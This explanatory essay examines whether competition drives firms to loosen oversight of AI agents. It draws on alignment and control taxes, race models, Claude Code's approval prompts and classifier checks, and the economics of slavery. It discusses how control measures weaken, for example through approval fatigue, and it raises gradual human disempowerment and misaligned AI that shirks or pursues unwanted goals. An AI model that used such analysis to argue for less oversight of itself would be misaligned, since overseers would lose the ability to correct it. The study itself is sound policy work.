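# Will Competition Push Firms to Loosen Control over AI Systems? Evidence from Economics, Coerced Labor and Deployed Agents

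## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Firms that use agents have to decide how much an agent may do before a person checks its work. Some people who write about AI safety expect competition to push firms toward less control. They argue that a tightly controlled agent gets less done, so firms that keep the controls will lose business to firms that drop them, until hardly any firm keeps them.

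Two software firms might use the same coding agent differently. At one, an engineer approves every command before the agent runs it. The other lets the agent run overnight and reads the result in the morning. Ordinary products allow both arrangements. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who tired of this could either confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment in which its tools can do little damage, or switch off the prompts. If the firm without approvals ships more software of the same quality, what happens to its rival?

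### Three premises

The answer "it loses business, or it drops the approvals too" rests on three premises:

1. Constraints lower output.
2. Competition rewards output.
3. Nothing else offsets that reward.

A constraint is any limit on what an AI system may do, whether a developer trains it into the model or someone imposes it from outside through permissions, monitoring or human approval. Autonomy is how much the system does without approval from a human or another system. A system can be both tightly constrained and highly autonomous. For example, an agent in a locked-down sandbox can work all night without anyone approving its actions.

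Researchers can test whether a constraint lowers output by giving the same model the same tasks with and without the constraint and comparing how much usable work it produces. Clearly higher output without the constraint supports the premise, while equal or lower output refutes it for that constraint. If an unsupervised agent deletes a database, the hours people spend restoring it count against its usable output.

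The alignment tax is the performance, money or time lost by training a model to behave safely. The control tax is what a firm loses by restricting, monitoring or approving what the model does once it is in use. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. He suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation the safer model needs to perform as well as a model without the safety training. If the safer model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to do so, the tax is 100%.

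The tax can be negative, although the word suggests a positive number. Leike notes that it was negative for most of OpenAI's customers, who preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training.

Young (2026) describes this idea geometrically in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*. A model represents whatever it is processing as a long list of numbers, and Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the space of such lists. Training can shift the model's representations by at most a distance B. If α is the angle between the safety direction and a capability direction, a shift of B along the safety direction gains B of safety and changes the capability by B cos α. At 90 degrees, the capability does not change, so the tax is zero. At smaller angles, the capability rises along with safety. At 120 degrees,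 the capability falls by half of B, but a developer who refuses to give up any capability can still gain B sin α of safety, about 87% of the full gain.

Young's "tax rate" for a single capability is cos² α, which runs from 0 to 1. Squaring removes the sign, so a high rate can accompany either a gain or a loss in capability. The theory does not supply the angle α, which must be measured for each model and capability. The premise that constraints lower output therefore has to be tested, and it may hold for coding but fail for customer service.

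The premise that competition rewards output is a claim about customers and rivals. Competitive pressure is how much a small change in a firm's output, cost or speed changes its chance of winning business or surviving. It is strong between evenly matched firms and weak for a firm that is far ahead. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the strong version of the premise in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that pressure from the group with an advantage eventually forces other groups to adopt that advantage or lose their resources. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for companies that sell access to language models, because their customers can switch so easily.

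Customers leaving a constrained product for a looser but otherwise similar one would support this premise, but products that differ only in their constraints are hard to find. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with more conservative safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which then gained wider adoption. But as Leike says, the products also differed in several other ways. Customers who pay extra for reliability would count against the premise, and so would customers who stay because other differences between products outweigh a few percent of output.

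Speed may also matter less than it seems. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a late entrant can free-ride on the front-runner's research and face less uncertainty about regulation. Where the first firm does win a large prize, strong competition can make the race riskier in formal models of racing firms, such as the one in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

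The premise that nothing else offsets the reward can fail in the most ways. Askell and colleagues say that liability law, regulation and market forces, such as customers avoiding unsafe products, keep firms careful in most industries. They suspect that all three are weaker for AI, partly because customers who cannot judge the safety of a complex model will not pay more for a safer one. For their analysis, they also assume that firms care only about profit, which they call a kind of worst case and do not find plausible.

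Some harm never reaches the customer. An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, faulty brakes injure pedestrians who had no say in which car the driver bought. Firms that cause serious harm and pay little for it would be evidence for the premise, while lawsuits, lost contracts or fines that cost firms more than they earned by loosening control would be evidence against it.

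### Four kinds of constraint

The word "constraint" covers at least four different things, and a finding about one may be worthless for another.

Developers train some constraints into the model, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. These apply wherever the model is used, so a customer who dislikes them generally has to find another model. Other constraints restrict the agent's actions from outside the model, such as a sandbox, a list of permitted commands or a block on network access. The firm that uses the agent can often lift these in a minute. Keeping them takes more work. Someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, which is why Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance.

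Human approval takes people's time, and it takes more as the number of actions grows. Approval also becomes less effective through what Anthropic describes as "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they are approving. A firm in that position bears the whole control tax but gets only part of the safety, so dropping the approvals would add less risk than an outsider might think.

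The denial of legal rights differs from the other items in this list because no single firm imposed it or can repeal it. An AI system cannot own property, sign an enforceable contract or sue. Competition might quickly push a firm to stop approving commands, but it cannot push the firm into granting its agent a legal right to property. The lack of rights also doesn't slow down any particular action. If it lowers the system's effort, it does so by weakening motive, since a system with goals of its own has less reason to work well when somebody else keeps the proceeds. Evidence that approval prompts slow a system down is therefore not evidence about the effects of denying it property rights, or vice versa.

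### When loosening pays

Suppose a constraint really does cost output. A firm gains by loosening it when

**g × V > s × d × L**

Here g is the proportional gain in output, V the yearly value of the output, d the added yearly chance of a serious incident, L the total loss from such an incident, and s the share of that loss the firm bears.

In an invented example of the rule, a firm's agents produce $10 million of output a year. Letting them run without approval would raise that by 25%, or $2.5 million. It would also add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an incident that costs $200 million in all, which is an expected loss of $4 million a year. The firm keeps the constraint if it bears the whole loss, but loosens it if it bears half, because its own expected loss is then only $2 million. The decision changes when the firm's share of the loss, s, is 2.5 / 4, or 62.5%.

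The rule adapts a test from American negligence law. In January 1944 a barge broke from its moorings in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. Hand (1947), who wrote the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held that the owner's liability for not keeping someone aboard depends on whether B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the injury. The precaution at issue was a person on watch, which is similar to having a person approve an agent's commands.

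In the rule for AI agents, g × V corresponds to B and d to P. Weil explains in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that P should be how much the precaution reduces the probability of an accident, since accidents happen to careful people too. Hand's test has no s because it counts the whole loss, whoever suffers it, while a firm that cares only about profit counts only the part it bears.

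The share of the harm that a firm pays for, s, can be small for several reasons. The simplest is that a firm cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who treats a $100,000 accident exactly like a $30,000 one, which makes s 30%. In the worked example, a firm with less than $125 million in assets would loosen control even if the courts held it liable for all the harm. Insurance may not solve this. Shavell's injurer may sensibly decline full coverage, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the injurer would never have borne. According to an article in Lawfare, this "judgment-proof problem" is one of the main reasons leading AI firms underinvest in safety.

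Liability law also leaves some losses with the victims. In the worked example, the firm that loosens fails Hand's test because $2.5 million is less than $4 million, but its victims would still have to show that in court. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* names the need for provable negligence as one of two main gaps in current law. If the output gain doubled to 50%, loosening would be worth $5 million, and the firm would pass the test and owe nothing if the incident happened. Outsiders would bear an expected loss of $4 million that counts as reasonable under the law. Weil objects that the Hand formula leads to too much activity of this kind.

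The example so far assumes that the firm has no rivals. Competition adds to the left-hand side of the rule. If staying constrained would also lose the firm $2 million a year in business to a competitor that had already loosened control, the reward for loosening rises to $4.5 million, and even a firm that bore the full loss from loosening would do it.

The rule depends on d, the added risk, which is the input firms are least likely to know. If the true added risk is 4 points instead of 2, the switch point falls to about 31%. If it is 1 point, loosening pays at any value of s. Two honest managers could therefore disagree about whether to loosen control over the same agent because they estimate d differently.

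### A cheaper constraint

Besides keeping the approvals or dropping them, a firm can make them less costly. The Alignment Forum's entry *Alignment tax* credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between finding the will to pay such a cost and reducing it. Reducing it shrinks g, because a firm gains less by removing a constraint that costs less.

Suppose the firm replaces human approval with an automatic check that stops only commands that look dangerous. The check recovers 20 of the 25 points of lost output and lets through a quarter of the added risk. The table compares the firm's expected yearly result, in millions of dollars, with its result when humans approve every action.

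| Arrangement | Firm bears 100% of the loss | Firm bears 50% | Firm bears 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic check | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| No constraint | −1.5 | +0.5 | +2.1 |

With the check available, the firm drops all control only if it bears less than about 17% of the loss, compared with 62.5% without it. So the three premises can all be true and the firm may still keep a constraint, though it will be a different one and, in this example, somewhat less effective.

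In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace approval prompts with such a check by default for many of its subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier, an automated filter that examines each of the agent's tool calls, and says the company no longer charges those subscribers for the extra computation. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* extends this idea by proposing very expensive safeguards for the few actions that could be catastrophic. Making 0.1% of actions a hundred times as costly adds only about 10% to the total bill, though Leike thought an increase of that size might be prohibitive. The proposal also depends on someone being able to identify the right 0.1% in advance.

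### Why people bring in coerced labor

Coerced labor is work taken under threat of force or legal penalty, including slavery, serfdom and penal contracts. Comparisons between coerced labor and AI take several forms. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* makes a legal comparison, on the grounds that AIs are owned and controlled by others, a status it calls "functionally equivalent to slavery." *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a moral comparison. It imagines an AI named Emma who is like a normal human in essential respects, and companies that will sell or rent AIs like her for their labor.

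The economic version of the argument bears most directly on competition. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that AI systems with human-level abilities will start out as property, with no right to refuse work or keep what they earn. It also argues that they will be somewhat misaligned, meaning they will sometimes pursue goals their developers and users do not want. It predicts that such workers will shirk and innovate little, as unfree people did, and that many will end up in the wrong jobs.

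Slavery was a crime against the people who suffered it, and no finding about its output or profits excuses it. Its history could show whether people who cannot keep what they earn produce less, in which kinds of work the difference is largest, and whether employers of free workers drove coercive ones out of business. It could not show how much an approval prompt slows a coding agent, because the prompt takes up an engineer's time and has nothing to do with the agent's willingness to work. It would also be a poor guide to any AI system that has no goals to spend earnings on.

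Windfall Trust also concedes that unfree labor was often immensely profitable for those who controlled it, while everyone else bore the costs. This concession may matter more to the question of competition than the rest of the essay, because competition between firms rewards the owner's profit whether or not the national economy grows. If coercion made slaveholders richer and their country poorer, competition among them gave none of them a reason to stop.

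## Economic models of rivalry and safety

Economists and AI researchers have built several formal models of rival AI developers, and the models' results differ on how rivalry affects safety. In some, each firm cuts safety because its rivals might. In others, firms delay so that a rival makes the first mistake, or spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profits. Much of the difference depends on whether a firm must give up speed to gain safety.

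### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

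Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its payoff to about 0.54. The other team's payoff drops to about 0.41, so it has a reason to cut safety as well.

The teams stop cutting safety when both reach 0.5. A team that cut to 0.4 would again win 59.5% of the time, but its payoff would be 0.24, slightly less than its current 0.25. Neither team can gain by changing its safety level alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team has half the payoff it would have had if both had stayed safe.

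For n teams with enmity e, the equilibrium safety level is µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. So safety falls with the number of teams and with enmity, and rises with µ. At µ = 2, the two teams above would choose full safety, because they would gain too little from cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

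| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk of disaster is higher when teams know more about capability. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When everyone's capability is public and e is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, because a rival could then overtake it only by dropping to zero safety. A leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore runs a 90% risk of disaster. People also seem to take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged in a simplified race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

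Almost all of this follows from defining a team's score as c − s, so that each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. If careful testing helped a team finish sooner, for example by catching errors before they spread, no team would have a reason to skip it.

### Market size

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed.

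The model also has a critical market size above which the firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but they still race when the market is larger than that.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the winner of a safe race gets 100, every firm loses 50 if doom occurs, no matter who causes it, and the chance of doom is 20%. With four equal firms, each expects 80/4 − 10 = +10. With ten, each expects 80/10 − 10 = −2. But a firm that quits while the other nine continue expects −10, because it gives up its share of the prize and still faces the risk of doom, so it stays in. The example holds that risk fixed, while in the model it also rises as firms enter. Dziuda gave this explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms in such a race may want industry-wide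 rules out of self-interest, since common constraints would reduce the pressure on all of them.

In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers conditional risk, the chance of doom once AGI arrives, when the number of firms is below the critical size, but raises that risk when the number is above it.

A likely reason is that a firm gives up its chance of finishing more safely later if it rushes. With four firms in the example, the end of the race is worth +10 to each, and extra resources bring that gain closer. Each firm then has more to lose by rushing, so it has reason to put more into safety. With ten firms, extra resources bring an expected loss closer, which makes waiting less attractive, so firms put more of those resources into speed. If this is right, a government that restricted computing power in a market with two or three firms could make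 the eventual AGI less safe.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the pressure on AI labs to race. In its model, each lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about how to control each level of capability when it reaches it. A lab delays another month only if doing so reduces risk enough.

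If three labs coordinated, they would accept a month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by at least 0.25%. When they race, they require a reduction of at least 8.3%. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, and 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. That third plays the same role as s, the firm's share of the loss, in the break-even rule. The other 7.5 points come from the chance to take the commercial prize from a rival. In this calibration, most of the pressure against delay therefore comes from competition for the prize, and disregard for the risk to others adds comparatively little on its own. The two effects also multiply each other, so the split in terms of final risk depends on which one Gan removes first.

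In Gan's model, labs divide their computing power among safety, capability research and serving customers. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. The risk of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. But the labs in this model earn nothing from serving customers. A lab that needed that revenue would lose much more money by responding this way.

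The two models also differ on whether one careful firm can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's calibration, rivals slow down only partially, and with a smaller prize they could speed up in response to modest restraint.

### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

A firm can also be unsafe by releasing a product too soon. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose whether to release an AI product now or test it first and release it later. Neither firm spends anything on safety, so the only drawback of testing is the delay. A safe product earns 1 per period for a firm that has the whole market. If a product is unsafe, its firm makes a liability payment and withdraws it. If the first product released turns out to be safe, its firm keeps more than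 half of the market when the rival enters.

Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the liability is 1, testing catches every flaw and the early firm keeps 80% of the market. The firms use the same technology, so either both products are safe or neither is. Their model then gives a firm these expected profits:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.225 | 0.090 |
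| Firm releases now | 0.260 | 0.175 |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested products and earn 0.175 each, although each would have earned 0.225 if both had waited.

Similar technology strengthens the incentive to release early, because if one firm's product is safe, so is the other's, and the two will share a market in which a head start is valuable. If the products' flaws are independent, there is a fair chance that the rival's product will fail and leave the market to the firm that waited. With the other numbers unchanged, a firm then prefers to wait if its rival waits (a payoff of 0.349 against 0.310) and to release if its rival releases (0.299 against 0.288), so both waiting and both releasing are stable outcomes. Choi and colleagues call the second a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". If the early firm kept only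 70% of the market, neither would rush.

Similar technology can also have the opposite effect when testing is poor, because a rival's release is then the best test available. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 60%, testing catches three-quarters of flaws, and the early firm keeps 60% of the market. If its rival releases now, a firm earns 0.16 by waiting to see what happens and 0.10 by releasing too. If its rival waits, the firm earns 0.069 by waiting too and 0.04 by releasing first. So both wait and earn about 0.14 together, although they would have earned 0.20 together if either or both had released early. Competition therefore makes them release later than would maximize their joint profit. The delay may still benefit the public if the harm from a flawed product is much larger than the liability.

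Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of a flaw rises, firms first rush, then wait for each other, and finally stay out of the first period even when they coordinate. Rushing is therefore worst when that chance is moderate. The waiting depends on firms being able to withdraw a bad product and learn from each other's failures. Those conditions fit a faulty chatbot better than an irreversible catastrophe.

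The risk of irreversible disaster can also restrain firms, according to the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. If full-speed racing raises both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, both firms do better by keeping level with safety research once racing carries a disaster risk of about 10% a year. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and when the risk is high, only restraint is.

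*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the opposite. In its model, the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy.

The difference seems to be whether a firm can reduce the danger it faces by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses stops the frontier from moving until its rival catches up. If a rival would create the same danger anyway, pausing does not make the firm any safer. Which case is more realistic probably depends on how far ahead the leading firm is.

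Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to reach the opposite result because its teams choose their level of safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond, so visibility lets each see that the other is still holding back.

### Replacement without a prize

A software firm deciding whether to approve its agents' commands might face the pressure that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), even if it isn't racing to build AGI. They expect AI systems to make better decisions than people about investment, supply chains and much else, and to work at a speed and scale that people cannot follow. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would then be at a serious disadvantage, perhaps enough to put them out of business.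 They write of decision-makers in general that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

According to the selection argument, competition loosens control over AI systems if some firms use less oversight than others, those firms grow faster, and the difference lasts. The firms don't have to be racing toward a finish line, and no manager has to decide that safety is unimportant.

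Kulveit and colleagues do not quantify this effect, but a simple calculation can illustrate it. Suppose strict firms grow by 5% a year and loose ones by 10%, and the two groups start out equal in size. The strict firms' share of the market falls from 50% to 28% after 20 years and to 9% after 50, so a modest difference in growth has a large effect, but slowly. If incidents destroyed 5% of loose firms each year, the loose group's growth would drop to 4.5%, slightly below the strict group's.

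Twenty years is also long enough for strict firms to replace approval prompts with cheaper automatic checks, and selection would act much less strongly against these. But this would not reassure Kulveit and colleagues, who worry that people will lose influence over the economy. If AI systems do the work and other AI systems check it, people could have very little influence left.

### When safer products sell better

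In all of these models except *AI Safety and Competition*, safety is costly to the firm that provides it, and even in that paper a firm has to wait for safety. Safety and output are substitutes here, meaning that a firm that wants more of one gets less of the other. They can also be complements, as when a customer-service chatbot that gives fewer false answers is both safer and better.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Mistakes cost the agencies money through lost reputation or fines, and more safety training makes them rarer. Tsoy assumes that this training does not make the model less useful.

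When safety lowers a firm's cost per sale, rivalry encourages it. Tsoy's formulas can illustrate this with two firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and whose cost per sale is half the most any customer would pay. If one firm cuts that cost by a fifth by preventing accidents, its profit before paying for the improvement rises by 60%, and its rival's falls by 13%. If both do it, each gains 44%. Part of the 60% gain comes from the rival, so a firm deciding alone will pay more for safety than it would if the two were maximizing their joint profit. Competition for customers also drives the labs in Gan's model to race, but here it favors safety because safety helps a firm win customers.

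The company that provides the AI model has a weaker incentive to invest in safety, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. It may therefore invest too little. This matters for the constraints that developers train into a model, because customers cannot easily add them later. In Tsoy's economic model, a legal minimum would raise safety, but a strict one would also cut profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

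Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly separates catastrophes from other accidents. It argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and that fierce competition should lead firms to spend substantially on preventing many kinds of accident. It also argues that leading AI companies neglect research on unlikely catastrophes. Competition could lead a firm to stop its agent from deleting customers' files while giving the same firm no reason to study whether the agent would behave differently if it were much more capable.

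In these models, whether rivalry helps preserve a constraint on an agent depends on who notices when it is missing. If the customer notices, rivalry can help preserve it. If the harm falls on strangers or is too rare for anyone to have seen it, the racing models are a better guide.

### The size of the trade-off

None of these models can show how much a constraint reduces speed or output. The modeler has to supply that number, and the results can be very sensitive to it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, doubling µ cut the two teams' chance of disaster from 50% to zero, and nobody has measured µ.

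Gan's model has the most realistic-looking figures. Three racing labs take 18 months to go from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. But Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and adjusted the strength of the contest to produce that share. Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

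The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no level of competition makes the labs race at the assumed pace. If time did not produce safety knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, so even coordinated labs would not slow down.

The argument about agents has the same gap. Any of these models could describe a firm that loses 1% of its output to a permission system or one that loses 30%, and the two firms might behave quite differently.

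## Economic models of coerced work

The models of racing developers take the cost of control as given, but economists who study coerced labor have tried to explain where it comes from. A person who works under threat can respond by slowing down, hiding their abilities, breaking tools or running away, so an owner sometimes profits more by using less force.

These models start from the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone (the agent) to act in your interest when you (the principal) cannot fully observe what they do. The agents in this literature are human workers, not AI systems. Employers of free workers have the same problem, but their workers keep their wages and can quit. Slaveholders took nearly everything an enslaved person produced, so that person had little reason to do work that nobody was there to enforce.

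### The cost of watching

Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, treats the cost of this enforcement, which he calls "policing costs", as central to slavery. An owner had to find out how much a person could produce and how little they could live on, and then hold them to both.

If policing enslaved workers cost nothing, freeing them would not change output. To buy their freedom, a worker would have to borrow everything the owner could ever have extracted from them, and repaying the loan would take exactly the same work. When policing is expensive, both sides can gain from loosening it.

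Suppose, with invented numbers, that a craftsman makes goods worth 100 a year under supervision. Food and housing cost 30 and supervision costs 45, so the owner keeps 25. Without supervision, the craftsman makes goods worth 110 and could pay the owner 50 a year and still keep 60. A field worker in a closely watched gang also produces 100 and needs 30 to live on, but supervision costs only 10, so the owner keeps 60. If the field worker would produce 70 working at their own pace, they could pay the owner at most 40. The owner therefore has a reason to loosen control over the craftsman but not over the field worker.

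Some American slaveholders let enslaved people sell their own labor in return for an annual fee, and some sold them their freedom. Barzel retells a story from Frederick Law Olmsted, a journalist who traveled through the slave states in the 1850s. The executor of an estate thought one enslaved man should earn the estate $150 a year, but the man brought in $18 and cost $45 in medical care. The executor then offered him his freedom for about $400, and the man soon raised the money through extra work in a tobacco factory and some help from a free brother.

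The story also suggests why many owners refused such deals. If working badly lowers the price of freedom, people who hope to buy it have a reason to work badly, and an archdeacon of Barbados complained of this. Neighboring owners objected for a different reason. A large free Black population made it easier for people to escape, so an owner who freed somebody raised the cost of holding people for everyone else. Barzel thinks this is why public opinion and state laws in the South often opposed manumission, the freeing of slaves. If so, owners as a group blocked a loosening of control that some of them would have found profitable.

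Supervision cost owners less when they could measure the result instead of watching the work. Olmsted watched women burning off a rice field under a foreman, with no individual targets. The planter estimated that they had covered at most a quarter of the ground usually covered when each worker had a fixed area to finish, though recent rain had made the work harder.

Another problem with fixed targets was that matching them to each person's ability would give everyone a reason to hide it. Barzel argues that owners set uniform daily quotas to avoid this, even though doing so wasted some of the labor they controlled. Olmsted reported that the fastest workers often finished by two in the afternoon. The weakest could work themselves to exhaustion trying to meet the quota. Barzel argues that even an owner who cared only about wealth would sometimes let them die from overwork, because making an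 exception would encourage others to feign weakness.

On this account, slavery lasted only in places and occupations where a slave's output, minus the cost of policing, exceeded a free worker's. So even if the much-disputed estimates of high productivity on Southern slave farms are right, they don't show that coercion generally raises output, because slavery would already have disappeared from work where it did worse. Barzel concedes that the historical tests of this theory are weak, because it is hard to find evidence that didn't also help suggest the theory.

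### Effort and care

Policing costs explain why some work was cheap to coerce, but not how threats affect the quality of the work. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, separates labor into effort and carefulness. Most jobs need some of both, but effort-intensive work depends mostly on visible exertion, while care-intensive work depends on attention and judgment that are hard to observe.

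The argument begins with the effects of threats, which make people exert themselves but also make them anxious. Fenoaltea draws on psychological research about arousal, roughly how keyed up a person is. Too much of it interferes with tasks that need concentration. Fenoaltea quotes an estimate that no more than 20 to 25% of men under attack in combat manage to fire their rifles. Battle is an extreme case, and a milder threat might do much less harm.

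Threats also create ill will. Anger too raises arousal, so it may help a worker dig faster, but it doesn't help with mental work. It also gives the worker a reason to do damage when nobody is looking. The owner's losses depend on how much there is to damage and how soon the owner would notice.

Pain and close supervision can extract a lot of work from a field gang at low cost, because a foreman can see from a distance who has fallen behind and a slow worker does little lasting harm. A cabinetmaker can work fast and still ruin expensive wood, and the owner may not find out about a weak joint until a customer complains. A business manager is even harder to supervise, because a bad year might be due to theft or bad luck, and an owner who punishes every bad year will punish honest managers too. In jobs like these, owners get better results from rewards and a degree of trust than from threats.

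Fenoaltea estimates that for every American slave in 1860 there was about $200 of livestock, equipment, buildings and other property that a careless or resentful worker could easily damage. That was a quarter of the average price of a slave. In a Roman vineyard, planting and preparing one iugerum (about a quarter of a hectare) cost roughly as much as buying a slave, and one worker tended about five iugera. Even if every worker had four dependents, the vines and other improvements came to about one slave's price per person, four times the American ratio. Fenoaltea uses this difference to explain why slave gangs were less efficient on Roman plantations than in the Americas.

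Mining shows a similar division. At Potosí, a silver mine in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. In the Colombian Chocó, many enslaved miners gained their freedom, which seems to contradict the theory. Fenoaltea argues that these miners recovered metal from loose deposits, which takes care more than strength. This may well be right, but there is a risk of calling work care-intensive because its workers were freed, and then citing their freedom as evidence for the theory. The vineyard figures are more convincing because they measure care independently of how owners treated workers.

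### Freedom as a reward

*Slavery and Information* (Dari-Mattiacci, 2013) models how owners' choice between punishment and reward depended on what they could observe. Owners could rely on punishment where they could see whether someone was working well. Elsewhere they did better by rewarding good results, and the largest reward they could offer was eventual freedom. The model therefore predicts more manumission in occupations that were hard to monitor, and Dari-Mattiacci found this pattern in evidence from Rome and the Atlantic slave societies.

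Rome is a useful case because manumission was common there. The historian William Westermann, whose work Barzel uses, writes that it happened constantly and widely in the ancient world, and that slaves had a partial right to own property, which they could put toward their freedom. However, slaves on the large plantations seem to have had as little chance of being freed as those in the American South. Westermann's figures for Athens between 349 and 329 BC fit the same pattern. Only 12 of 79 freed men had worked in agriculture, and none of 56 freed women had. These counts would be better evidence if they included how many farm workers stayed enslaved, since a city with few enslaved farm workers would also free few of them.

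Skilled workers might have gained freedom more often for reasons other than their owners' need for careful work. In the West Indies, domestic servants and tradesmen had better chances of freedom than field workers, but they also knew their owners personally and had more ways to earn cash. These advantages could explain part of the correlation between occupation and freedom.

One American example shows how hard it is to isolate the profit motive. The economist John Moes cited two planters who let enslaved people on their plantations buy their freedom. Fenoaltea concludes that both were almost certainly the same man, John McDonogh of Louisiana, and that he actually ran a brickyard and construction firm that used skilled craftsmen. The use of skilled labor fits the theory about care. But McDonogh also refused $5,000 for a man whose self-purchase price he had set at $600, which looks more like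 philanthropy than profit-seeking.

A promise of freedom gave an enslaved person a reason to work carefully for years, while the owner kept the power to punish them, sell them or break the promise.

Owners may also have been slow to loosen control when the work no longer required it. After the Civil War, Southern agriculture moved from gangs to sharecropping, in which families farmed a plot for a share of the crop. Supervision dropped abruptly, which Fenoaltea takes as a sign that the gangs had been supervised more than the workers' skill level required. Enslaved workers who no longer needed watching could not demand to be left alone or look for another employer, as free workers can, so unnecessary supervision could last much longer.

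### Coercion and the option to leave

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models how much an employer will spend on force. A worker chooses an effort level *a* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the work succeeds. Success yields output *x*, which sells at price *P*, and failure yields nothing. The employer can pay the worker a wage after success or punish the worker after failure, but cannot collect a fine because the worker has no savings.

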